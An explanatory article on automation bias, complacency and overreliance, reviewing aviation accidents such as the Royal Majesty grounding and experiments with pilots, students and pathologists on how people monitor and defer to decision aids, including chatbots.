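# Automation bias, complacency and overreliance on AI decision aids

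## What automation bias, complacency and overreliance are

Automation bias, automation complacency and overreliance are related terms for the mistakes people make when a decision aid they are using is wrong. A decision aid is a system that warns, recommends or answers while a person keeps the final decision, such as a cockpit warning light, prescribing software or a chatbot. Psychologists first studied these mistakes in aviation, and the research has since spread to medicine, law, programming and everyday use of language models.

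An error of commission is acting on a decision aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. For example, prescribing software might recommend the full dose of a drug based on an old kidney test, when a newer result, one click away, calls for half the dose. A doctor who signs the prescription without opening the newer result makes an error of commission.

An error of omission means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. On 10 June 1995, for example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that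 the antenna cable of the satellite navigation receiver had come loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current.

The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps, then showed the abbreviations SOL and DR on a display about three inches high. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The autopilot had a loud alarm that would go off if its own dead-reckoned position differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres, but the receiver was now dead reckoning too, so the two positions agreed. For more than 30 hours the wind and sea pushed the ship sideways while its displays showed it on course. A depth alarm might still have saved it, but according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal,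 Part II*, the crew had left that alarm set to zero metres instead of three.

All the watch officers testified that they knew what SOL and DR meant but had not seen them. In the last hours, lookouts reported lights that should not have been visible from the shipping lane, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer took no action. He told the captain that he had sighted a buoy when he had not, partly because he had checked the GPS and it showed the ship on track. As often happens in real accidents, the case mixed two types of error. It began with an error of omission and ended with an officer trusting the GPS position despite contrary signs, which is much closer to an error of commission.

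### Where the terms came from

"Complacency" is the oldest of the three terms. It entered the literature through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme that NASA opened in April 1976 for pilots, controllers and anyone else who had seen something dangerous. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) quotes a 1976 definition of complacency as self-satisfaction, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in order, that may lead to a lapse of vigilance.

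The scheme drew 1,464 reports in its first three months. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) warned that automation had brought human problems whose potential for serious trouble "may not be fully understood". In one of their examples, radar data processing failed for five minutes at the Miami air traffic control centre. The "display frozen" indicator failed too, so the controllers saw an outdated picture that seemed normal. A few years later, the crew of a military transport found their aircraft 1,000 feet below its assigned altitude and still descending. The pilot explained that after the autopilot has worked perfectly for several hours, one tends to leave altitude out of the regular instrument scan.

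The 1976 definition describes self-satisfaction, a state of mind that nobody can observe in a cockpit, so researchers moved towards defining complacency by behaviour. In the sense that is easiest to test, automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the situation requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. The word still implies some blame, and critics doubt that it explains anything.

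The term "automation bias" comes from the work of psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five of their studies, describes two kinds of error. People commit omission errors when they fail to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They commit commission errors when they follow an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite other information that contradicts it. Commission errors therefore include both failing to check the other information and checking it but following the aid anyway. In both cases, people show automation bias, a tendency to use an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information themselves.

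The meaning of "overreliance" is less settled. The NTSB listed the watch officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first among the probable causes of the Royal Majesty grounding, ahead of poor training, deficiencies in the system's design and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. Here the word refers to a cause, and something like a fault of character. In recent research on AI advice, it describes a result. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and underreliance as rejecting correct ones. This narrower sense is more useful because it leaves open why the person accepted the wrong answer.

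Complacency concerns how people monitor a system, automation bias concerns how they make decisions, and overreliance concerns the outcome. The terms overlap most in errors of omission. A person can miss an unannounced fault by not watching the instruments or by treating the lack of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong, and the two look the same to an observer. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that researchers had typically treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects, and proposed a single model of both based on attention.

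### The four outcomes of advice

An aid's advice is right or wrong, and the person accepts it or rejects it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | The aid helps, or confirms what the person already thought | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | The person catches the error |

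If an aid is designed to warn of problems, the absence of a warning also counts as advice that there is no problem. A person who then carries on has accepted that advice.

Much of the alarm about automation comes from looking only at the lower left cell. One experiment Skitka reports shows what this leaves out. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

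Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without one missed 0.18. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. These figures cover only the monitor's failures, so they are not enough to conclude that it should be removed.

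Yet the students with the monitor did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because they gained nearly twice as much when it was right as they lost when it failed. On the 88 events where the monitor was right, students who had it averaged 83.03 correct responses and students without it 71.85, a gain of about 11. Subtracting these figures from the totals gives the scores on the 12 events where it failed: about 5.6 with the monitor and 11.8 without, a loss of about 6.

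That balance depends on how often the aid is wrong. If the students had behaved the same way with a monitor that failed on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12, the gain and the loss would have cancelled out. This is only a rough guide, because they might well have checked a worse monitor more often. The comparison also treats every event as equally important, which is reasonable for button presses in a laboratory, but in a hospital or a cockpit one accepted error can outweigh many small gains.

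People can rely too much on an aid without overestimating how good it is. The students underestimated the monitor. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed 81%, and their estimate of how often its instructions were correct was too low by about the same amount.

### Three kinds of aid

Some aids, such as smoke detectors and ships' depth alarms, alert people to problems. These aids are silent most of the time, so the typical error is omission, in which the person hears nothing and assumes that all is well. Designers can reduce the danger by making it obvious when the aid itself has failed. The failures on the Royal Majesty and in the Miami control room were not obvious.

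Other aids recommend a specific action, as the prescribing software does, and these tend to lead to errors of commission. Skitka's monitor both alerted and recommended, so it allows a rough comparison. Students missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce and followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. The gap may reflect the particular task, in which steering took constant attention and pressing the suggested button took almost none. Still, the students could have checked the instructions with little more than a glance, because the same screen showed gauges they knew were accurate.

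A third group of aids, chatbots built on language models, answer open questions, and their answers are harder to check. There is usually no gauge to compare the answer with, and users often ask because they do not know the answer themselves. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right on half of them. One question asked which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct version of the chatbot's answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong version was Asian elephants, with nothing in it to show that it was wrong.

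Participants made both kinds of mistake even though they could look things up elsewhere. Some checked the chatbot every time, and others never thought it necessary. Checking everything is hardly practical outside an experiment. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. The time and effort needed to check an aid's output is called its verification cost, and for open-ended answers it can be almost as much as doing the work unaided would take.

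A single open-ended answer can also lead to both errors. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. Relying on a wrong notice period in the summary is an error of commission, while missing a penalty clause because the summary left it out is an error of omission. The omission is probably harder to catch, since every sentence in the summary may be true.

### Misuse and disuse

People also rely on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the standard terms for both errors. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can appear as a failure of monitoring or a biased decision, so it includes both complacency and automation bias. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, contrast the Royal Majesty with a case from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part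 of the benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to a mistake about base rates, or how often the problem occurs. Suppose a fault arises on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off on one healthy flight in 100. Over 1,000 flights, the crew can expect one true alarm and about ten false ones, so an alarm that seems excellent is wrong roughly ten out of every eleven times it goes off. The designers may have chosen this trade-off to avoid ever missing a fault, but a crew that has lived with it for a year will be slow to react.

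Such complaints are as old as the worry about complacency. In the 1970s, one pilot who flew short routes estimated that each pilot got about 360 altitude alerts a month, most of them in normal operation. The NASA report by Billings and colleagues that described the frozen radar in Miami also included a captain's account of a landing at San Francisco, during which a ground proximity warning to pull up went off. The captain knew that an unusually steep descent had triggered it, and landed. The captain thought the system immensely valuable but added that a few malfunctions were enough to make pilots doubt it.

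Reducing misuse can increase disuse, and vice versa. Teaching people to distrust an aid will probably make them accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate the aid is and how serious each kind of mistake is. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for the practice, by designers and managers, of automating a task without due regard for how people will then perform, leaving the operator with whatever the machine does not do. They held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

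### Four explanations

Researchers disagree about why people accept a machine's errors, and there are four views in the literature. On the shortcut view, people accept the aid's answer instead of checking for themselves because it is less work. On the attention view, people shift their attention from a machine that rarely fails to something else. On the rational-reliance view, deferring to an accurate aid is usually reasonable, even though it means accepting an occasional error. On the design view, the causes lie in systems and organisations, and calling an operator complacent explains little.

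## The view that people use the machine as a substitute for checking

The view that people use the machine as a substitute for checking comes from Mosier and Skitka, who argued in 1996 that people treat a machine's output as a heuristic, or a rule of thumb that saves effort. A pilot who suspects an engine fire could read the temperature gauges, look for smoke and compare the signs. But if a computer has already displayed a conclusion, it takes much less effort to act when the computer recommends it and otherwise carry on. This rule usually works because aids are usually right, but when they are wrong it produces errors of both commission and omission.

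*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, lists the reasons Mosier and Skitka gave for why people use the machine as a substitute for checking. People spare themselves mental effort, they treat the computer as an authority, and they share responsibility with it as they would with a colleague. All three reasons could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

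### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

Saving effort is often sensible, since a pilot who checked every reading before every decision would have no time to fly. But people may skip a check even when it would be quick and the stakes are high. Dzindolet and colleagues give the example of an American Airlines Boeing 757 that was descending towards Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer and picked the first match it listed. That beacon was at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon hit a mountain.

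If people use advice in place of their own work, its effect should depend on whether they have already done that work when they receive it. Dzindolet and her co-workers showed students about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When students saw the result from a "contrast detector" before answering, they were wrong on 27% of the photographs where the detector was wrong and 13% of those where it was right. In other experiments, students answered before seeing the detector's result, and at the end they chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the detector's. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

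This fits the shortcut view, but the experiments are not closely comparable. One counted errors on each photograph, while the others asked for a single choice about a reward, so the students' preference for relying on themselves may have come from the question rather than the order. There is also no figure for how often students would have been wrong on the same photographs without a detector.

The authority explanation is that people see computers as cleverer than themselves and conform, as they might with a senior officer. Unlike the explanation that people rely on the computer to save effort, it predicts that a person could check the gauges, see that they contradict the computer, and side with the computer anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players in a trust game studied a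 partner's record and judged whether the partner would cooperate. Among players who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% chose to cooperate when they had no advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as an AI's encouraged it. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

In Skitka's own research, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted obedience to wrong recommendations when all the contrary information was easy to see. The link was fairly weak in a later study where people had to look for the information, as they do in most cockpits, wards and offices. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group concluded that as information becomes harder to get, people's beliefs about computers matter less and their effort and vigilance matter more.

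The last explanation is based on research on groups. People tend to try less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. On this account, people treat the machine as another member of the group and leave part of the watching to it. They may do so even when they know they will be held responsible for the result.

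### Would the students have missed the events anyway?

People miss events on gauges even without automation, so a missed event does not by itself show that someone relied on a machine. In the student experiment described earlier, both groups faced the same six unannounced events on the same screen. Students who had no monitor caught nearly all of them, so the task was within the students' abilities, and having a monitor made them worse at it. This is the best single piece of evidence for the shortcut view because it rules out ordinary carelessness.

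Skitka's questioning of the students afterwards also ruled out a misunderstanding about the gauges. Every student who had the monitor remembered that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Three of the 40 said the monitor was completely reliable, but even they estimated that it had failed some of the time.

The questionnaire gives some support to the idea of shared responsibility. Students who said the monitor had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, or who believed it made them more accurate, missed more events and followed more wrong instructions. Both beliefs correlated at 0.44 with missed events, and at 0.59 and 0.66 with wrong instructions followed, which is high for research of this kind. However, the students answered after the session, so an hour of relying on the monitor may have led them to these beliefs.

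The students' estimates of how often the monitor failed are harder to interpret, because the commentary seems to contradict the table. Skitka writes that students who thought the monitor most reliable made the fewest errors. But the table lists the percentage of events on which students thought the monitor had failed, and the correlations with errors are negative. If the table is labelled correctly, students who thought the monitor less reliable made fewer errors, as common sense suggests. In that case, trust did affect how much the students checked, even though on average they trusted the monitor less than it deserved.

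Students with the monitor rated the task just as difficult as the other group did, reported the same effort, and steered no more accurately. This fits poorly with the idea that they used the monitor to save effort, which should have made the session feel easier or left them more attention for steering. The saving may have been too small to notice, or the constant demands of steering may have filled whatever time the monitor freed. It is also possible that the students did not choose to save effort and their attention simply drifted.

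The conditions were also very different from those of a real job. The students took part for course credit, and a gauge in the red zone went back to normal by itself after ten seconds, so nothing bad happened when they missed it. Pressing the button that the monitor recommended was easy and carried no penalty if the recommendation was wrong. The monitor failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, and few employers would keep such an unreliable system. People might check a more reliable one even less, though they might check more if lives depended on it. The experiment shows that a monitor can reduce checking, but not how much it would do so among people who have trained for years and fear the consequences of a mistake.

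### Airline pilots and the false fire warning

Professional pilots make the same kinds of error, at least in simulators. In 1992, Mosier and two colleagues tested pilots with a simulated engine fire and an electronic checklist that recommended shutting down the wrong engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots complied. Among pilots who used a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake without any computer advising it, so the automation was responsible for some but not all of the errors.

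In a fuller follow-up study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two others had airline pilots fly simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The trade publication Aviation Today describes the displays as very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the computer displayed a false fire message during the flight, nearly every pilot shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

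Some of them did not know that they had broken it. They justified the shutdown by saying they remembered several other indicators of the fire, none of which had been present. The same thing happened in a later study of crews. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience makes pilots prone to see what they expect. A pilot who has learned that fire warnings come with high temperatures may remember a high temperature that was not indicated.

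Phantom memory makes the pilots' errors harder to explain, because their own accounts cannot establish what happened. A pilot who sincerely reports having checked the other indicators might have looked at them and mistaken a normal reading for an abnormal one, or might never have looked and reconstructed the readings later from knowledge of what a fire looks like.

The pilots also missed events that the automation did not point out. The more experienced pilots made more of these errors of omission than the less experienced ones. This fits the shortcut view if the habit of relying on the machine grows stronger each time the machine turns out to be right, but it fits equally well with attention fading after long exposure.

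The experimenters told some of the pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, hoping this would help, but it made no significant difference. When they went back to the data, they found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation had double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier takes this as a sign that accountability encourages a more analytical approach. That may be right, but this evidence is weaker than the original result, because the experimenters assigned the external pressure, whereas pilots brought the inner sense of responsibility with them or reported it afterwards. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to say that they feel accountable.

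A simulator leaves out much of what might make a pilot hesitate or hurry. Shutting down the wrong engine puts no one in danger, and pilots can't use the smell of smoke, or its absence, to judge a warning. The experimenters also planted the false message, so the study can show how pilots respond to one but not how often a working crew would encounter one.

Time pressure may be part of the explanation. In a 2007 study by Mosier and four colleagues, pilots diagnosed faults from cockpit information that sometimes conflicted. When it did, they took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. When they had to decide quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant readings and made less accurate diagnoses. Pilots therefore respond to contradictions they notice, but whether they notice them depends partly on how much time they have to look. This supports the idea that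 they skip checks because checking takes time and effort.

### Does a second person help?

Most airliners have two pilots, and each is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Two people might notice more than one, but each might also watch less because they share the responsibility. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. The students did the same simulated flight task as before, and the monitor again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped to watch. The second student also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties.

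On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither figure differed significantly between the pairs and the students who worked alone. The second person may have been no help, or shared responsibility may have cancelled out the benefit of having one. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, and the multiplication problems may have kept the second student from watching much.

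The same experiment compared three kinds of training. The experimenters told one group that they could check the monitor's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they must. They told a third group that they must check, and also explained the two kinds of error and how people come to make them. Half of the participants in each group also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

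| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation had a reliable effect. Ordering the students to check did little, and the word "Verify" had no measurable effect, perhaps because it appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, so the students couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt. Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions within about an hour of learning about the danger.

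None of the training reduced the number of missed events. One likely reason is that an instruction from the monitor prompts people to check at a definite moment, but nothing prompts them when the monitor misses an event. They can catch that event only by watching the gauges constantly, which is the work the monitor was supposed to take over.

Student pairs are a poor substitute for airline crews, who have set procedures for cross-checking each other. In a companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center, two-person crews of professional pilots also made both kinds of error. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it does not show whether crews do better than individuals.

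The value of a second pilot has since become a practical question, because the industry is considering flights with only one pilot at the controls for part of the time. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (2025) describes tests of this idea for EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, in a full Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The tests examined workload, situational awareness and decision making in normal flight and when something failed. These bear on how well a lone pilot could catch a machine's mistake, but they don't directly measure how many planted errors a pilot accepts.

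### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A student who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked at them and believed the monitor instead. Making the contrary information more prominent might help people who fail to look, but it would not help people who see it and dismiss it. Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios that included the contrary information in the question, so nobody could overlook it.

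In the first of these, 70 students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices between following the computer and following the gauges. For each choice, the experimenters stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were (each 90%, 80% or 50%) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges −1, so a student with no preference would average zero.

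The average score was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, the great majority of students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges, and when the two were equally reliable, students split about evenly. Individual students' averages clustered around +0.33 and −0.33, which Skitka took as a sign that some people prefer computers and others prefer gauges. But many of these students may have differed only in how they broke ties. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in six, and the two were tied in six. A student who always followed the more reliable source and sided with the computer in every tie would score exactly (6 − 6 + 6) ÷ 18, or +0.33. One who sided with the gauges in every tie would score −0.33.

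Two further scenarios tested whether people prefer acting to doing nothing. This was a concern about the flight experiments because the monitor's wrong instructions always told students to press a button, while the gauges often indicated that they should do nothing. In one scenario, 69 students imagined a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. In the other, 61 students imagined a similar disagreement in a nuclear power station. Again, students showed no overall preference for the computer, but they tended to follow whichever source recommended action. In the nuclear scenario, they followed the computer about two-thirds of the time when it recommended a shutdown, and followed the gauges about as often when the gauges indicated one.

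Some of the commission errors in the flight experiments may therefore reflect a readiness to act and have little to do with computers, but that readiness cannot explain the missed events. It is also not always a mistake. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show nothing wrong. If the chance of overheating was 50% beforehand, and the two sources err independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Shutting down a reactor on a 31% chance of a radioactive leak is reasonable, even though it means following the less reliable source. A more realistic starting probability would make the chance much lower, but the students had no information about the starting probability.

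Skitka concluded that people commit these errors because they fail to look, not because they discount what they see. The scenarios show only that students have no built-in preference for computers when someone hands them both readings, states the odds and gives them time to think. People in a cockpit have to find the readings themselves, do not know the exact odds and are usually busy with other tasks. Under those conditions, they might still see a contrary reading and explain it away.

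Later researchers recorded whether people had checked. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. The readings that could confirm or contradict a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer recorded every check. In earlier experiments with this simulation, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not opened all the readings they needed, and only a minority of the participants who opened everything accepted the wrong diagnosis. This agrees with Skitka's view that most commission errors come from incomplete checking.

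But Manzey and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that a minority of people saw the contradictory readings and discounted them. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, and use "weak" for cases in which the person never consults the evidence. As an example of the strong kind, they cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, an expert replaced a sound estimate with a wrong one from the AI. In another 29 cases, changing to the AI's estimate improved the result, so never deferring to the AI would also have made some results worse.

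Manzey and colleagues also found that some people opened the right readings but did not take them in. The shortcut view does not easily explain this, because people who open a reading have not saved the effort of checking.

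## The view that people stop watching a machine that rarely fails

On the attention view, most errors that people make with decision aids begin when their attention is elsewhere, even if they have the right reading open. People with several jobs to do attend to whichever seems to need it, and a job that a machine has been handling well seems to need very little attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of this shift. A pilot who has stopped scanning an engine gauge will miss a fault that triggers no alarm, which is an error of omission. A doctor who glances at a test result without taking it in may sign a wrong prescription, which is an error of commission.

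The attention view is that people may be working just as hard on something else, rather than saving effort as the shortcut view suggests. If the attention view is right, people with nothing else to do should monitor a machine well.

### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this view with 40 people and a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, the participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the engine for malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participants had to notice it themselves.

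For some participants the routine's reliability was constant, and it detected either about 88% of malfunctions or just over half. For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. People caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the engine was their only task, people caught nearly every failure, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

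The participants could therefore read the gauges, but having other work to do made them monitor less well. This is the best evidence for the attention view, because the shortcut view does not obviously explain why people would stop taking shortcuts when they have only one task.

The result does not fit neatly with the usual summary that people stop watching reliable machines, because one of the constant routines missed almost half of all malfunctions. The varying routine caught about 70% of malfunctions on average, between the two constant ones, so average reliability cannot explain the gap. Consistency seems to have mattered more. Perhaps people settle into a habit with a machine that always behaves the same way, even a poor one, while a machine that gets noticeably worse every 20 minutes keeps breaking the habit.

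A low catch rate also does not prove that people watched less than they should have. Someone with three tasks cannot look at everything, and how often they should check the engine is a separate question, discussed under the rational-reliance view.

### From frequent failures to a single one

Even the better routine in the 1993 experiment failed far more often than most equipment in a working cockpit. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a session. People with other tasks to do often missed the failure, more so when it came near the end of the session than near the beginning. Because each participant had only one chance to catch a failure, the results are weak evidence about any individual.

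Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the comparison of constant and varying reliability and again found that people monitored a consistently reliable system poorly. The problem was worse when nobody had explained to them why the automation behaved as it did. An explanation may help because people can use it to judge when trouble is likely and watch more closely then.

May and colleagues (1993) tested automation at a range of reliability levels. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, as the attention view predicts. But even with the least reliable automation, they caught fewer problems than people who did the whole job by hand. Handing a task to a machine seems to reduce the attention people give the task, even when the machine is unreliable.

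People also overlook some kinds of failure more often than others. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they caught fewer failures of both kinds when the workload was high. Unlike a false alarm, a miss doesn't draw a person's attention to the display.

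Aids that direct people's attention can create the same problem. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants in a simulated air traffic control task had both an advanced aid and a simpler one that highlighted aircraft at risk of conflict. Having both could help when the advanced aid failed and the highlighting still worked. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at noticing problems, apparently because they had relied on it to choose which aircraft to look at.

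### Why a better machine can leave a worse monitor

Checking a gauge takes time away from other tasks, such as steering. If a machine fails in one case out of ten, a person who checks every case will regularly find a failure. If it fails in one case out of 1,000, they may check for weeks and find nothing, whereas if they neglect the steering, the effects show within seconds. People also get less practice at recognising failures when failures are rarer.

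Poorer monitoring does not necessarily lead to a worse result, because the result depends on how many problems get past both the machine and the person. The 1993 figures suggest that, out of 100 malfunctions, the routine with a constant 88% reliability would leave 12 for the person to find, and someone who caught 33% of those would miss eight. The varying routine would leave about 30, and someone who caught 82% of those would miss about five. The person would therefore miss fewer malfunctions with the less reliable machine, but this estimate is rough because the 33% is an average over both constant groups.

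That advantage disappears once the machine is good enough. If a routine caught 99 malfunctions out of 100, at most one would be missed, even if the person stopped watching. Making a mediocre aid somewhat more reliable may therefore do harm, but making it much more reliable almost certainly helps. There is still a danger that the one malfunction the machine misses is serious and nobody is watching.

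### When is an aid too poor to help?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled the results of 20 studies and estimated that when an aid is right less than about 70% of the time, people do worse with it than without it. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, put the threshold nearer 75% and noted that people may keep relying on an aid that falls below it, even when they would do better to ignore it.

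This seems odd, because a person could ignore a bad aid and do no worse than without it. One explanation comes from the attention view. If people pay less attention to any task that a machine has taken over, as the experiment by May and colleagues suggests, then their own performance drops, and a bad aid helps too little to make up for it.

In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved their judgements, but the 60% aid did not. This result fits a reliability threshold of 70% or 75%, but it fits 65% or 80% equally well.

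The 70% figure is an average and a poor rule for any particular aid, because an aid's value depends heavily on how well people do without it. An aid that is right 70% of the time can help a person who would be right 55% of the time alone, but it offers very little to one who would be right 95% of the time. The figure also means little when problems are rare. If a fault arises on one flight in 1,000, a warning light that never comes on is useless even though it is right 99.9% of the time.

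Two equally reliable aids can also affect attention differently. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a steering task while an alert warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. In both experiments, the alert was wrong about 20 of 80 aircraft. In the first it missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms, and in the second it missed four and gave 16 false alarms. Pilots were less inclined to act on the alert that gave more false alarms, yet they steered better with it and judged conflicts more accurately. Because it seldom missed a conflict, they could safely ignore the traffic display until the alert went off.

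This favours sensitive alarms, but about half the aircraft in these experiments were on a collision course. In normal air traffic hardly any would be, so most alerts from a system set to miss almost nothing would be false alarms.

### Three routes to a wrong repair

The experiments so far mostly concern missed failures. Showing that commission errors have the same cause requires knowing what people were attending to when they followed bad advice. Manzey and colleagues tried to find this out with their simulated life-support system, in which participants had to click on a reading to see it.

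In their first experiment, 42 engineering students worked with an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours and then got one wrong. The experimenters had told them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of another 14 students who had no aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 who followed the aid, seven had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened all of them, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who followed the aid went through the readings at their usual pace, while those who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something looked odd and they stopped to think.

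The second experiment tested this directly. It had 88 students, and the computer stopped the simulation as soon as each had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. The experimenters then asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Only 11 students had followed the aid:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much too low.
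- One had opened them all, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading they had checked. Manzey and colleagues compare checking a reading without taking it in to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking straight at because their attention is elsewhere. If they are right, inattention explains 10 of the 11 errors, and only one student weighed the evidence and accepted the machine's diagnosis.

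Eleven people is a small number, and the four who seemed to look at the nitrogen flow without taking it in may have seen the real figure and dismissed it. They would have expected a normal flow if the aid's diagnosis had been correct, so they may then have remembered the figure that fitted their decision, much as the airline pilots remembered signs of a fire that were never there. However, the experimenters asked their questions immediately, which left less time for memory to change, and the unvarying pace in the first experiment also supports inattention as the explanation.

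The first experiment also suggests where the attention went. Besides repairing faults, the students had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. Those whose aid both diagnosed and repaired the faults immediately got better at recording the carbon dioxide on time, and they rated their workload lower, but they were no quicker to click on the icon. In Skitka's student experiment, too, the monitor did not improve steering. So people sometimes put the attention they withdraw from an automated task into their other work, but researchers have often found no sign of this.

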